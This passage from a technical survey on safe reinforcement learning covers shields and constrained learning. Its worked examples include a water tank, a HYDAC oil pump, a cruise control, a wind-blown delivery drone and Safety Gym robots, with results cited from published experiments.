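A most permissive shield leaves every safe policy available, so the best policy in the larger MDP is also the best safe policy. Wen, Ehlers and Topcu had already proved a similar result in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (2015), and the simulated-car case covers a more general theorem. In their example, two robots take turns moving on a square grid, and one must avoid colliding with the other. A program first computed the most permissive safe strategy. That robot then learned an unknown reward within the strategy, using a form of Q-learning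 that assumes the worst about the other robot's moves. Alshiekh and colleagues consider the main advance of their method to be its smaller model, which can leave out everything irrelevant to safety.

Wen and colleagues also showed that the optimality result covers only rules that something bad must never happen, because any violation of such a rule occurs at a definite step. Suppose the robot must also keep returning to one of two corners. It can always delay the next visit by one more move, but it can't do so forever, so no most permissive strategy exists. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by setting deadlines for the next visit. On a three-by-three grid, where the discounted reward could not exceed 10, the tightest deadline gave 8.09 and the loosest 9.86. The loosest deadline needed a larger model, and the learning time rose from 10 to 276 seconds.

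### The experiments

For the tank, Alshiekh and colleagues made up an energy function with several local minima, so that some water levels used less energy than neighbouring levels but not the least overall. A program computed an overriding shield in less than a second. They then trained two algorithms with and without it: Q-learning, and a variant called SARSA, which updates its estimates with the action the policy takes next rather than the best one. All four learners reached an optimal policy, and the shielded ones took significantly less time. Könighofer and colleagues explain that shields often speed up learning because the learner spends no time on unsafe parts of the problem and gathers more experience in the safe ones.

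In another experiment, the method of overriding the learner's actions affected the result. A robot on a grid of 15 by 9 squares had to visit two coloured regions in order, without hitting a wall or a second robot that circled the centre. The learner submitted either one action or a ranking of three, and was either punished for rejected actions or not. All the shielded versions were safe, but only the one that ranked three actions and received no punishments found the best path.

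Alshiekh and colleagues don't explain this result. Punishing unsafe choices shouldn't change which safe policy is best, since the robot can always choose a safe action and avoid the punishment. Training lasted only about 100 episodes, so the worse paths may reflect slower exploration.

Penalties did better in a comparison by Krasowski and colleagues, who trained five algorithms to stabilise a simulated quadrotor. Recording the learner's original action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. When the shield chose replacements at random, recording the executed action made performance worse. But Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the executed action, so that the learner does not associate it with the wrong one. The disagreement may come partly from the algorithms, because some of those in the quadrotor test learn best from actions chosen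 by their own policy, whereas Q-learning can learn from any action. An engineer would probably have to test both methods on the specific task.

Shields also did better than penalties alone. On a nine-by-nine grid, a learner with a large penalty for unsafe actions but no shield never reached the maximum reward, while a shielded one did. In a driving simulation, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game Seaquest, however, the learner scored about the same with or without the shield, although the shield made sure that the submarine surfaced before its oxygen ran out.

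### The limits of the model

Könighofer and colleagues stress in their 2025 review that the guarantee depends on the model, as it did for the car on a wet road. If the tank springs a leak and loses 2 litres a second, the shield still allows the valve to close at 4 litres, and the tank is empty two seconds later. In the game, such a drop leads to the paradise state and counts as a win. A shield can't correct faulty perception either, for example when a vision system mistakes one object for another. Designers therefore need a fallback, such as braking or landing, for states outside the safe set. If no action is perfectly safe even in the model, as with a drone in wind, a shield has to work with probabilities instead.

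The other main restriction is the size of the model. One tank has about 600 states. If two such tanks share a rule, such as that their valves may not both be open, the combined model has 360,000 states. Three tanks have 216 million and four have about 130 billion. The best methods can handle models with billions of states, according to Könighofer and colleagues, but real applications may need far more. Leaving out irrelevant features helps, as with the tank's heater, but parts connected by a shared rule must still be modelled together.

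Even with a good model, a most permissive shield can be awkward to use. It intervenes only when the learner is about to take an unsafe action, and *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that this can make a system oscillate at the edge of the safe set. If a nearly full tank were the cheapest to heat, the learner would keep trying to add water and the shield would keep blocking it. Könighofer and colleagues add that a shield can slow learning, because exploring unsafe states can help a learner generalise.

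Pranger and Könighofer's Python library makes shields easier to use by computing them and connecting them to standard learning software. It writes the model of the environment automatically for a family of grid worlds. For other tasks, users have to write the model themselves in a specialised modelling language, and the library can still handle only small state spaces.

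## An oil pump and a cruise control: enforcing safety before or after learning

The shield for the hot-water tank worked with whole litres and whole seconds. Many machines need finer measurements, and no program can list every possible speed or volume. Computer scientists at Aalborg University in Denmark and their partners have studied two such systems for years: an industrial oil pump and a car's cruise control. They have also run experiments on whether to add the shield before or after the learner trains.

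The pump comes from the German company HYDAC. It fills an accumulator, a vessel that holds oil under pressure for a machine. *Automatic Synthesis of Robust and Optimal Controllers* (Cassez, Jessen and colleagues, 2009) describes the task of keeping the volume of oil between 4.9 and 25.1 litres at all times, and as low as possible within those limits. More oil means higher pressure, which takes more energy and wears out the machine faster. The machine repeats the same pattern of demand every 20 seconds and uses about 14 litres each time, but its rate can vary by 0.1 litres a second in either direction. The pump delivers 2.2 litres a second and must wait at least two seconds between switches.

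A controller that waited until the volume fell to 4.9 litres would switch the pump on too late. Between the tenth and twelfth seconds of each cycle, the machine uses up to 2.6 litres a second. Even with the pump running, the accumulator can lose 0.4 litres a second, or 0.8 litres over those two seconds, so it must hold at least 5.7 litres when this period starts.

In the cruise control example, a car called Ego follows a car called Front. Once a second, each car accelerates, keeps its speed or brakes, and Ego chooses first. Front may brake at any moment and can reverse. Ego must never come too close, but should otherwise follow as closely as possible. The cost of a run is therefore the distance between the cars, added up over time.

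### First the safe strategy, then the cheapest one

Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues (2019) describe in *SOS* how Uppaal Stratego, a tool developed at Aalborg, handles such tasks in two steps. The first step ignores the probabilities in the model and treats every uncertain event as an opponent's move, as in the tank's game. Solving this game gives the most permissive safe strategy, which lists all the safe actions in each state. The second step restores the probabilities, and a learner searches for the strategy with the lowest average cost that uses only those actions. The first step requires only the possible events, because safety has to hold whichever of them occur, while the second also requires their probabilities to calculate the average cost.

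Each step takes one line of code. For the cruise control, Uppaal's website gives these:

strategy safe = control: A[] dist > 5

strategy safeFast = minE (D) [<=100]: <> time >= 100 under safe

The symbol A[] means "at every moment of every run", so the first line specifies a strategy that always keeps the distance above 5. The second line minimises the expected value of D, the accumulated distance, over 100 seconds. The words "under safe" restrict the learner to the safe actions.

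When Ego chose at random among all its actions, it came too close to Front in about 85 per cent of runs. The safe strategy prevented this but allowed Ego to stay parked or drive backwards. Ego's average distance from Front was 138 when it chose at random among the safe actions and 24 when it followed the learned strategy.

In another example on the website, a traveller has to arrive within 60 minutes. Going by car is fastest, at 15.4 minutes on average, but one trip in eleven runs into heavy traffic and can take up to 140 minutes. A bicycle always takes 42 to 45 minutes. With the deadline as a hard constraint, the learned strategy is to wait a short time for a train and go by bicycle if none comes. This guarantees arrival on time and takes 22.4 minutes on average, 7 minutes longer than going by car.

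### Turning continuous states into a grid

A program can solve the game in the first step only if the number of states is finite. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) therefore divides the possible states into a grid of cells. For each cell and action, a program lists the cells that the system may reach by the next decision. It then works backwards from failure to find the safe cells, as in the tank example.

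If these lists are complete, the shield is also safe for the original system, because the game allows for the worst state in every cell. This can make the shield too strict. For example, the car approaching a cliff needs v²/20 metres to stop. One cell might contain distances of 19 to 20 metres and speeds of 19 to 20 metres per second. The car can't stop in time from 19 metres at 20 metres per second, so the whole cell counts as unsafe, although a car at the opposite corner needs only about 18 of its 20 metres.

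Smaller cells reduce this loss, but the grid then has many more of them. For the cruise control, a grid of about 190,000 cells was so coarse that the program found no safe strategy from the starting state. Halving the width of the cells produced a usable shield but required 1.5 million cells.

Completing the lists is the hard part, because calculating exactly which cells the system can reach may take very long even for simple equations of motion, and for some equations no algorithm can do it. Brorholt and colleagues instead use a program that picks evenly spaced points in a cell, simulates each one until the next decision, and records where it ends up. With n points along each of k dimensions, this takes nᵏ simulations per cell and action. Random effects either count as another dimension or take their worst value.

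Sampling can miss unsafe states within a cell. In the cliff example, a program that tested only the middle of the cell would simulate a car 19.5 metres from the edge, travelling at 19.5 metres per second. This car needs about 19 metres to stop, so the program would wrongly classify the cell as safe. Too few samples can therefore make a shield too permissive, which is more dangerous than the excessive strictness caused by coarse cells.

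### Statistically safe, but not proved safe

To measure how often this happens, Brorholt and colleagues let an agent choose actions at random for a million runs, with the shield overriding the unsafe ones. They found no violations in the cruise control or the pump once the grid was fine enough. This gives 99 per cent confidence that at least 99.9995 per cent of such runs are safe, so up to about five in a million could still fail.

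They also compared their method with a rigorous one, JuliaReach, on a smaller problem: keeping a ball bouncing with as few hits as possible. JuliaReach calculates a region certain to contain every state the ball can reach, so its shield is safe by construction. On the same grid, JuliaReach took 41 hours and the sampling method took 19 minutes.

| System | Method | Cells | Build time |
|---|---|---|---|
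| Bouncing ball | Rigorous | 3.6 million | 41 hours |
| Bouncing ball | Sampling | 3.6 million | 19 minutes |
| Cruise control | Sampling | 1.5 million | 36 minutes |
| Oil pump | Sampling | 1.1 million | 5 hours 23 minutes |

The sampling times in the table are for four points per dimension. With two points, the pump's shield took only 32 minutes. The two shields for the ball were very similar, though the rigorous one was slightly stricter. The ball is a fairly easy case for the rigorous method because its equations are linear.

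The number of samples did affect safety. On a coarser grid, with two points per dimension, the random agent dropped the ball in at least one run. With four points it never did. However, a million successful runs can't rule out a rarer failure, and they are evidence only about the agent used in them. Brorholt and colleagues chose a random agent because a trained one may avoid danger by itself and seldom test the shield. But an agent that minimises cost may keep returning to a few states at the edge of the safe set, and it could fail more often than the random one if the program missed a transition there.

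### Training with the shield or adding it later

Brorholt and colleagues call a shield that is active during training a "pre-shield" and one added to a finished policy a "post-shield". Other authors use "pre-shield" for masking and "post-shield" for overriding. Both usages fit these experiments, because the pre-shield gives the learner a list of safe actions during training and the post-shield corrects a trained policy.

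For the cruise control, a policy was first trained without a shield, with a penalty of 10 for each violation. The shield was then added, and four ways of replacing the actions it blocked were tested. Finally, a new policy was trained with the shield in place.

| Policy | Cost | Change | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield added later, random safe replacement | 11,371 | – | 13.50 |
| Shield added later, fewest interventions | 11,791 | +3.7% | 11.43 |
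| Shield added later, replacement the policy rates highest | 11,493 | +1.1% | 14.55 |
| Shield added later, lowest cost | 10,768 | −5.3% | 17.43 |
| Trained under the shield | 6,912 | −39.2% | – |

Choosing the lowest-cost replacement action saved only 5.3 per cent, whereas training under the shield saved 39.2 per cent. The replacement rule saved less because it controls the car only when the shield intervenes. The rest of the time, the car follows a policy learned without the shield.

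Suppose this policy tries to keep a gap of 6 metres, which is too small for the shield to allow. Ego closes in, the shield makes it brake, the gap widens to 20 metres, and Ego closes in again. Its average gap might be 13 metres. Choosing better replacement actions could make the braking gentler and bring the average down to 12. A steady gap of 9 metres would be safe and have an even lower cost, but the policy didn't learn it when training without a shield because a 6-metre gap had a lower cost. A learner that trains under the shield finds that closing in leads to forced braking, so it can learn to keep the steady gap.

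The same reasoning may explain why it did not help to use the policy's highest-rated action, one of the options Pranger and Könighofer suggest. The policy rates actions as if the car could later take ones that the shield will block.

The size of the saving is specific to one task and one training set-up. A penalty of 10 is small, and a policy trained with a larger one might have conflicted less with the shield. But Brorholt and colleagues found the same general pattern in their other test systems, including the pump. Training under the shield is also better in theory, for the reason given in the simulated-car case. Adding a shield later makes most sense when a controller already exists and retraining it is impractical.

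They also trained learners without a shield, using penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 for each violation. They repeated each training ten times and evaluated each policy on 1,000 runs. Low penalties gave the lowest costs, but the policies were unsafe. Higher penalties reduced the violations but did not rule them out. In the bouncing-ball game, for instance, a policy trained with a penalty of 1,000 for dropping the ball was still unsafe.

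### Why low cost leads to the edge of the safe set

Every litre of oil in the accumulator adds to the cost, so the safe policy with the lowest cost lets the volume fall as far as the shield allows. Similarly, the smallest safe gap between two cars has the lowest cost. A small model error that does no harm in the middle of the safe set can break the safety rule at the edge.

Bacci, Bouyer and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal and Robust Controller Synthesis*, calculated the size of this effect for the pump. If the machine's demand were known exactly, a controller could keep the volume between 4.9 and 5.84 litres, with an average of at most 5.43. But real demand can be 0.1 litres a second higher than expected during the ten seconds of each cycle in which the machine uses oil. That adds up to 1 litre, more than the width of the range. In the worst case, the volume would fall below the limit within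 a single cycle.

Allowing for this variation widens the range to 4.9 to 7.16 litres and raises the average volume of oil by about 13 per cent, to 6.15 litres. Bacci and colleagues suggest that the difference shows how much HYDAC could gain from more precise equipment.

HYDAC's own controllers stayed much further from the lower limit. The simpler one switched the pump on at a low volume and off at a high one. According to Cassez and colleagues, the lowest safe volume for switching on is 5.76 litres, which is the limit of 4.9 litres plus the 0.8 litres that the accumulator can lose while the pump is running and 0.06 litres for sensor error. The controller was safe, but it ran the pump until the accumulator was nearly full, and the average volume in simulation was 13.45 litres.

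The company's second controller used 400 lines of code to calculate switching times from the previous cycle. Its average was 11.16 litres, and the engineers' simulations showed no violations. Cassez and colleagues could not verify the full program, but they analysed a simplified version with fixed switching times and found that it could break the volume limits after four cycles if demand varied in the worst possible way. A simulation of ten cycles with the full program showed no such problem. Random variations mostly cancel out, so simulations, like statistical tests of a shield, are unlikely to produce a long series of errors in the same direction.

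Cassez and colleagues then computed their own controllers by solving a game. These controllers measure the volume once per cycle and look up the switching times for it. To make the game small enough to solve, they rounded time and volume. Zhao, Zhan and colleagues (2012), in *A "Hybrid" Approach for Synthesizing Optimal Controllers of Hybrid Systems*, point out that such rounding can produce an incorrect controller. Cassez and colleagues guarded against this with two safety margins and a separate check.

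One margin kept the volume in the game between 5 and 25 litres, 0.1 litres inside the real limits. The other required each cycle to end 0.1 to 0.4 litres inside the range of starting volumes for which the controller works, so that small errors could not put the next cycle's starting volume outside it. A verification program then tested one of the controllers in continuous time, including errors in the sensor and the switching times, and confirmed that the volume never fell below 4.97 litres. Without the 0.1-litre margin, the same errors could have taken it to about 4.87, just below the real limit of 4.9.

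These margins added little to the guaranteed average volume. Raising the second margin from 0.1 to 0.4 litres increased it from 8.2 to 8.45 litres on the coarser time grid, and only from 7.95 to 8.05 litres on a grid with half-second steps. In simulation, the new controllers averaged about 7.5 litres, a third less than HYDAC's better controller.

Later methods reduced the volume further by using exact formulas where possible. Zhao and colleagues improved on the earlier result by up to 7.5 per cent, while still allowing for errors in demand, volume and timing. Bacci and colleagues achieved a still lower volume of 6.15 litres, but part of that gain came from making the problem easier, since they relaxed the rule about waiting between switches and let the pump run more often.

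### Smaller shields and larger systems

A shield with a million cells may not fit on the small computer inside a pump or a car, but neighbouring cells often have the same safe actions, so a program can merge them. For the cruise control, Ashok and colleagues turned a strategy with almost 6 million entries into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, with about 2,700 nodes. The tree was just as safe and followed Front just as closely. A smaller tree with 1,247 nodes was also safe, but Ego had to stay further behind Front.

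*UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer tool that builds shields automatically within Uppaal. For the bouncing ball, the tool computed a shield of 1.43 million cells in under four minutes, and a separate program merged these into 2,972 regions in another minute. A learner trained under this shield kept the ball in the air in all 10,000 test runs. This is weaker evidence than a million runs, since it is still consistent with a failure rate of up to one in 1,900.

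In the 2023 experiments, the researchers had to decide for each model how to cover its random effects. Coshy instead runs the simulator several times from each point. This makes it easier to use and allows more kinds of randomness, but it may miss rare outcomes, which can be dangerous.

Researchers outside Aalborg have also used the two-step workflow. *Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Driving in a Moving Block Railway System* (Basile, ter Beek and Legay, 2020) applies Uppaal Stratego to a simulated train. A control centre repeatedly sends the train a limit on how far it may go, and the train must never pass that limit, even when messages arrive late. Without a strategy, the train passed it in about 12 per cent of runs. The tool found a safe strategy in seven seconds, but that strategy also allowed the train to stay at the start forever. With actions picked at random from the safe ones, the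 train took 338 seconds on average, and learning reduced this to 331.

The researchers also varied how far ahead the train was allowed to go. Cutting this limit from five units to three made the learned strategy about 7 seconds slower. Raising it to ten made almost no difference, because the train was already travelling at nearly its best speed.

Unlike the sampling method, this workflow explored every state of the game, so its guarantee was exact within the model. But the researchers had to simplify their railway model considerably, limiting the train's position to whole numbers from 0 to 20. When they doubled the length of the route, with the train allowed ten units ahead, the computer ran out of memory.

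## A delivery drone in wind: when no action is perfectly safe

The shields for the tank and the pump have to keep the system safe in every event the model allows, however unlikely. In gusty wind, such a shield may have to keep a drone far from every building, or on the ground. A probabilistic shield instead permits any action whose risk of failure is low enough.

Könighofer and colleagues demonstrate this in their 2025 review with a simulated drone that delivers a package across a grid in which some cells contain buildings. Each cell has its own wind direction, and at every step the wind has a 5 per cent chance of pushing the drone in that direction. The drone earns a reward for reaching its target and loses reward for hitting a building and for each step it takes. They trained it without a shield and with three shields, which looked 20 steps ahead and allowed a risk of 0, 0.03 or 0.05.

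Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest and narrowest path between the buildings, where the risk of a crash was fairly high. With a shield that permitted a risk of 0.03 or 0.05, it still flew between them but kept slightly further from the walls. With a permitted risk of 0, it took the longest path, all the way round the buildings. The drone crashed less often during training when the permitted risk was lower. But the two shields that permitted some risk led to faster learning and a higher reward than the zero-risk shield or no shield.

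The zero-risk shield earned less because its detour took more steps. The drone also earned less without a shield than with either of the other two shields, because training lasted only about 400,000 steps and the unshielded drone spent part of them crashing. Those two shields ruled out the riskiest routes and left most of the useful ones, so the learner had less to search. With unlimited training, an unshielded learner should earn at least as much as a shielded one, because a shield only removes policies.

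### From failure probabilities to a shield

To build such a shield, a program needs the probabilities in the model as well as the list of possible events. Let xₕ(s) be the lowest probability of failure within h steps of state s, if the controller acts as safely as it can. It is 1 in a failure state, and x₀(s) is 0 everywhere else. The program then works backwards, one step at a time:

riskₕ(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) xₕ₋₁(s′)

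xₕ(s) = the lowest riskₕ(s, a) among the actions a

The first line gives the risk of taking action a now and acting as safely as possible afterwards. The shield permits the action if this risk is at most the limit ε. The computation time grows in proportion to the number of states, actions and steps.

Suppose a drone flies alongside a building. At each step it can fly straight on or move one cell away from the wall, but with probability 0.05 the wind pushes it one cell towards the wall instead. In the cell next to the wall, both actions have a 0.05 risk of hitting the wall in one step. Over two steps, flying on has a risk of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975, while moving away has a risk of 0.05, because once the drone has moved, a single gust can't push it into the wall. One cell further out, both actions have a two-step risk of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025.

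With a two-step look-ahead and a limit of 0.05, a drone next to the wall may move away but may not fly on. With a limit of 0.03, neither action meets it. In such a state, Pranger and Könighofer's shield permits only the least risky action, which here is to move away. With a limit of 0 and a look-ahead of 20 steps, the drone would have to stay at least 21 cells from the wall, although the chance of 20 gusts in a row is only about one in 10²⁶.

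The look-ahead is finite for a similar reason. A failure with a probability of one in 1,000 at each step has a 63 per cent chance of happening within 1,000 steps, and is almost certain given enough time. Limiting the probability of failure over an infinite future would therefore often be nearly as strict as allowing no risk at all. Könighofer and colleagues suggest looking ahead for the length of the mission, the life of the battery or the time a safety procedure takes.

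Earlier probabilistic shields used a relative limit. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, permitted an action if

δ × (its risk) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in that state

With δ = 0.5, the shield permits actions with up to twice the lowest available risk. If the safest action has a risk of 2 per cent, the limit is 4 per cent, and if it has a risk of 30 per cent, the limit is 60 per cent. At least one action always qualifies, so this shield needs no fallback, but it can permit very dangerous actions when even the safest one is risky.

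Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. By leaving out the dots, they cut the model for one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹², which the program then analysed in pieces. In a small maze with one ghost, the learner won 84 per cent of its training games with the shield and 4 per cent without. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, it won no games with or without the shield, though the shield raised its average score from −129 to 340. The shield checked only ten steps ahead, too few to keep the player from being surrounded.

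### Small risks that add up

A shield that limits the risk of each action does not necessarily limit the risk of a whole run. Könighofer and colleagues show this with a four-step example. At each step the agent chooses between action A, which is perfectly safe, and action B, which fails with probability 0.1. The probability of failure over all four steps must not exceed 0.1, so the agent may use B at most once.

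Suppose that the agent has already used B and survived. If it uses B again and then chooses A until the end, the risk from this point on is 0.1, which is within the limit. The shield therefore permits B, and the same calculation applies at every step. An agent that always chooses B fails with probability

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.344

That is more than three times the limit, even though the shield approved every action.

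Permissive policies avoid this by counting the risk already taken. They allow B only if the agent has not used it before, which keeps the total risk at 0.1. Könighofer and colleagues object that these policies are hard to compute and tend to be too cautious, since they forbid actions because of dangers the agent has already survived. They prefer the first kind of shield, which permits any action that still leaves it possible to meet the limit.

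This is much the same disagreement as the one over Haviv's coin toss in the Arizona case. A controller that starts afresh after surviving B has no reason to count the earlier risk against its limit. But if the operator set the limit for whole runs, the controller has to count that risk, or there will be about 344 failures in 1,000 runs instead of 100.

Jansen and colleagues had already acknowledged that a series of bad choices could break the rule with high probability under their shield. They considered judging each action by the worst choices that could follow it, which would give a guarantee but might leave no permitted action. In the four-step example, an agent that always chooses A never fails, but this test would block even A at the start because three uses of B could follow, with a combined risk of 27.1 per cent.

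### Carrying the remaining risk in the state

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to limit the risk of failure over a whole run without giving up reward unnecessarily. Their problem is to maximise the expected discounted reward while keeping the probability of ever failing at or below p. This is a constrained MDP because the probability of failure is the average of a quantity that is 1 in runs that fail and 0 in the others. Linear programming, the exact method used in the Arizona case, becomes slow for large models.

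They add the remaining risk allowance, q, to the state. A run starts with q = p. At each step the agent chooses an action a and also an allowance q′(s′) for every state s′ that might come next. These choices must satisfy two conditions:

Σ P(s′ | s, a) q′(s′) ≤ q

q′(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′

Here β(s′) is the lowest possible probability of ever failing from s′, which is 1 if s′ is a failure state. The first condition prevents the agent from allocating more risk, on average, than it has. The second prevents it from setting a risk limit that no policy can meet.

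In the four-step example, the agent starts with q = 0.1. If it chooses B, the first condition becomes

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × q′ ≤ 0.1

so q′ must be 0 and the agent has to choose A from then on. If it chooses A first, it can carry the whole allowance forward and use B later. The agent may also choose at random, as long as the first condition holds on average. With an allowance of 0.05, for instance, it could toss a coin between A and B.

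The agent can also divide its risk allowance unevenly. Suppose a drone has 4 per cent left, and its next move is equally likely to take it into a sheltered street or a windy one. It can keep 4 per cent for each street, or none for the sheltered street and 8 per cent for the windy one, where avoiding all risk might require a long detour. The agent learns which division earns the most reward. McMahan's method for deterministic policies works similarly, except that it divides the reward still required.

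The proof of safety is by induction on the number of steps. The probability of failure within zero steps is 0 in any state that is not a failure state, so it is at most q. Suppose the probability of failure within n steps never exceeds the allowance. Then the probability of failure within n + 1 steps is at most Σ P(s′ | s, a) q′(s′), which the first condition keeps at or below q. The bound therefore holds for any number of steps, and a run that starts with allowance p fails with probability at most p. The proof does not depend on how good the policy is, so the guarantee also holds during training. The agent always has a permitted action, because the least risky action always satisfies both conditions.

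To prove that the method keeps the best safe policy, take any policy for the original problem that fails with probability at most p. After every history, set the allowance to that policy's actual probability of failing from then on. These allowances satisfy the first condition because the probability of failure now is the average of the probabilities after the next step. They satisfy the second because no policy can fail less often than the minimum. The enlarged MDP therefore contains every safe policy, with the same reward, and no unsafe ones. Its best policy is the best safe policy, and an ordinary learning algorithm can search for it.

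This argument requires the exact values of β, but in practice a program computes approximations. The usual backward calculation approaches β from below, which would make the drone look safer than it is. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a variant that gives an upper bound. Safety then still holds, and the lost reward shrinks to zero as the bound gets tighter, if some policy has a risk strictly below p.

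They tested the method on simulated tasks with limits between 0.001 and 0.05. In one, an agent crosses a grid with lava in the middle, and 4 per cent of its moves go in the wrong direction. In another, a version of Pac-Man, the safety model has more than 100,000 states. The shielded learner stayed within its limit throughout training on every task, and on the grid tasks with a single goal it reached almost the maximum reward. It usually learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded learner, but much more slowly on the lava grid, because the direct route was too risky and it had to find a way across a bridge or around the edge.

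Two standard algorithms for learning under a budget, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, kept to the limits but earned much less reward. This may be partly because such low limits are difficult for them. When the researchers raised the limit to 0.5, CPO reached the best policy on the two simplest tasks, though far more slowly than the shielded learner. The comparison also favours the shield because it receives the probabilities of all safety-relevant events in advance, while the other two algorithms have to learn from experience.

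*SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) extends the method to rules that contain one probability inside another. Its example requires that, with probability at least 0.9, the agent always remains in states from which it could avoid failure forever with probability at least 0.6. For a drone, a human pilot might take over whenever the second probability falls below 0.6, in which case the rule means that at least 90 per cent of flights never need the pilot.

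Such a rule needs more than a single allowance, so the state includes one number for each probability in the rule and a yes-or-no value for each condition. The agent's neural network can output any mixture of actions and any future values. If the output breaks a condition, the program blends it with one known to be safe until the result complies. As before, every policy used in training satisfies the rule, and the best compliant policy remains available.

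### When the probabilities are unknown

These methods assume that we know how often the wind blows the drone off course. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes only that we know which transitions are possible. The program counts how often each transition occurs during training, and every 1,000 episodes it updates its estimates and computes a new shield.

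Since the data are limited, some of the risk estimates are ranges. If an action's risk lies between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, a "robust" shield uses the higher figure and blocks the action, while an "optimistic" shield uses the lower figure and permits it. But blocking an action also prevents the agent from collecting data that might show it to be safe. The researchers therefore let the agent ignore the shield in 5 per cent of steps and choose at random among all actions. This helped it find better routes in two of the five test environments, but it also left the agent without full protection during training.

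Caution did not always make the final policy safer. In a simulation of two aircraft, the agent found an imperfect route early and collected a lot of data about it. The range for that route became narrow, so it looked safer than routes the agent had hardly tried, and the robust shield kept the agent on the imperfect route.

The length of the look-ahead made a large difference in two other environments. In the first, the agent chooses between two roads and then follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other gives more reward but carries a risk of slipping. In the second, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well and earns more by going closer. The limit on risk was 5 per cent in both.

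| Look-ahead, in steps | Two roads: reward | Two roads: unsafe runs | Gravity well: reward | Gravity well: unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the risky road and failed in 40 per cent of runs, eight times the limit. At the gravity well, each increase in the look-ahead made the agent safer but reduced its reward. A designer who picks a short look-ahead to save computing time may therefore relax the safety rule without noticing. These shields also do not count any risk taken before the current state, so they have the weakness of the four-step example even when their estimates are accurate.

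### Safest first, then cheapest

A fixed limit is difficult to apply when conditions vary. If the limit is 5 per cent and the safest flight on a stormy day has a risk of 8 per cent, no policy complies. Lexicographic methods first find the lowest possible risk and then set the limit relative to it:

choose the cheapest π with risk(π) ≤ lowest possible risk + slack

The slack is the tolerance in the definition from *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*.

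Suppose a drone has three routes:

| Route | Risk of a crash | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Around the buildings | 1.00% | 100 |
| Along the river | 1.01% | 70 |
| Between the buildings | 1.80% | 60 |

With no slack, only the first route qualifies, so there is nothing left to optimise. This excludes the river route, which would use 30 per cent less energy but cause one extra crash in 10,000 flights. With a slack of 0.1 percentage points, the method selects the river route, and with a slack of one point, it selects the route between the buildings.

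In *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) added slack to an earlier model that ranked objectives strictly, and tested their planning algorithm on semi-autonomous driving. They argue that a strict order can be too rigid because it rules out trade-offs like the drone's.

Slack limits only the extra risk, so on the stormy day a slack of one point permits a total risk of 9 per cent. An operator would probably also want an absolute limit, above which the drone stays on the ground.

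The total risk also depends on whether the slack applies to the whole policy or to each action. In the four-step example, the lowest possible risk is zero. A slack of 0.1 for the whole policy allows one use of B, but the same slack at every step allows four, for a total risk of 34.4 per cent. If the slack covers the whole policy and the probabilities are known, the second step is the problem that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues solved, with p equal to the lowest possible risk plus the slack.

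Learning is harder without a known model. Whether B is acceptable depends on how much slack the agent has already used, so a table with one value for each state and action, as in Q-learning, does not contain enough information. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, note that the few earlier learning methods for ranked objectives were heuristics without guarantees, because the Bellman equation does not apply to them. Some also failed to reach the goal. Tercan and Prabhu propose fixes and a different algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, but they claim only that the algorithm might solve these problems.

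## Simulated robots in Safety Gym: learning under a cost budget

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to do a job on a cluttered floor without touching certain things. The drone's shields needed the probability of each gust, or at least a list of possible gusts, but the learner here starts with no model of the dangers and discovers them by running into them. No program can compute a safe set in advance without such a model, so researchers treat the tasks as constrained MDPs with a budget for violations.

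Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe three robots in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Point turns and drives on a flat surface, Car has two separately driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. Each robot has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of places. The dangers include fragile vases, pillars, moving objects, wrong buttons and circular areas the robot should stay out of. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so the robot can't memorise a safe route.

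An episode lasts 1,000 steps. Each step on which the robot does something unsafe counts as one violation, even if it touches two things at once. The experiments used a budget of 25 violations per episode, and most later work uses the same budget.

Ray and colleagues rank any policy that breaks the budget below any policy that meets it. Reward is therefore secondary here too, although it measures task progress instead of an electricity bill. They also argue for keeping safety rules separate from the reward because the rules can be reused. For example, a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building. They acknowledge the objection that someone still has to write the rule, and that a mistake in it can make the robot unsafe.

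The original software relied on a package whose developers stopped supporting it after 2021. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the software and added two robots, tasks with camera images, and tasks in which running robots must obey a speed limit.

### Adjusting the price of a violation

The Lagrangian method puts a price λ on each violation and changes the price during training. With J(π) for the average return, C(π) for the average number of violations per episode and d for the budget, it looks for a policy and a price that solve

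max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ ( C(π) − d )

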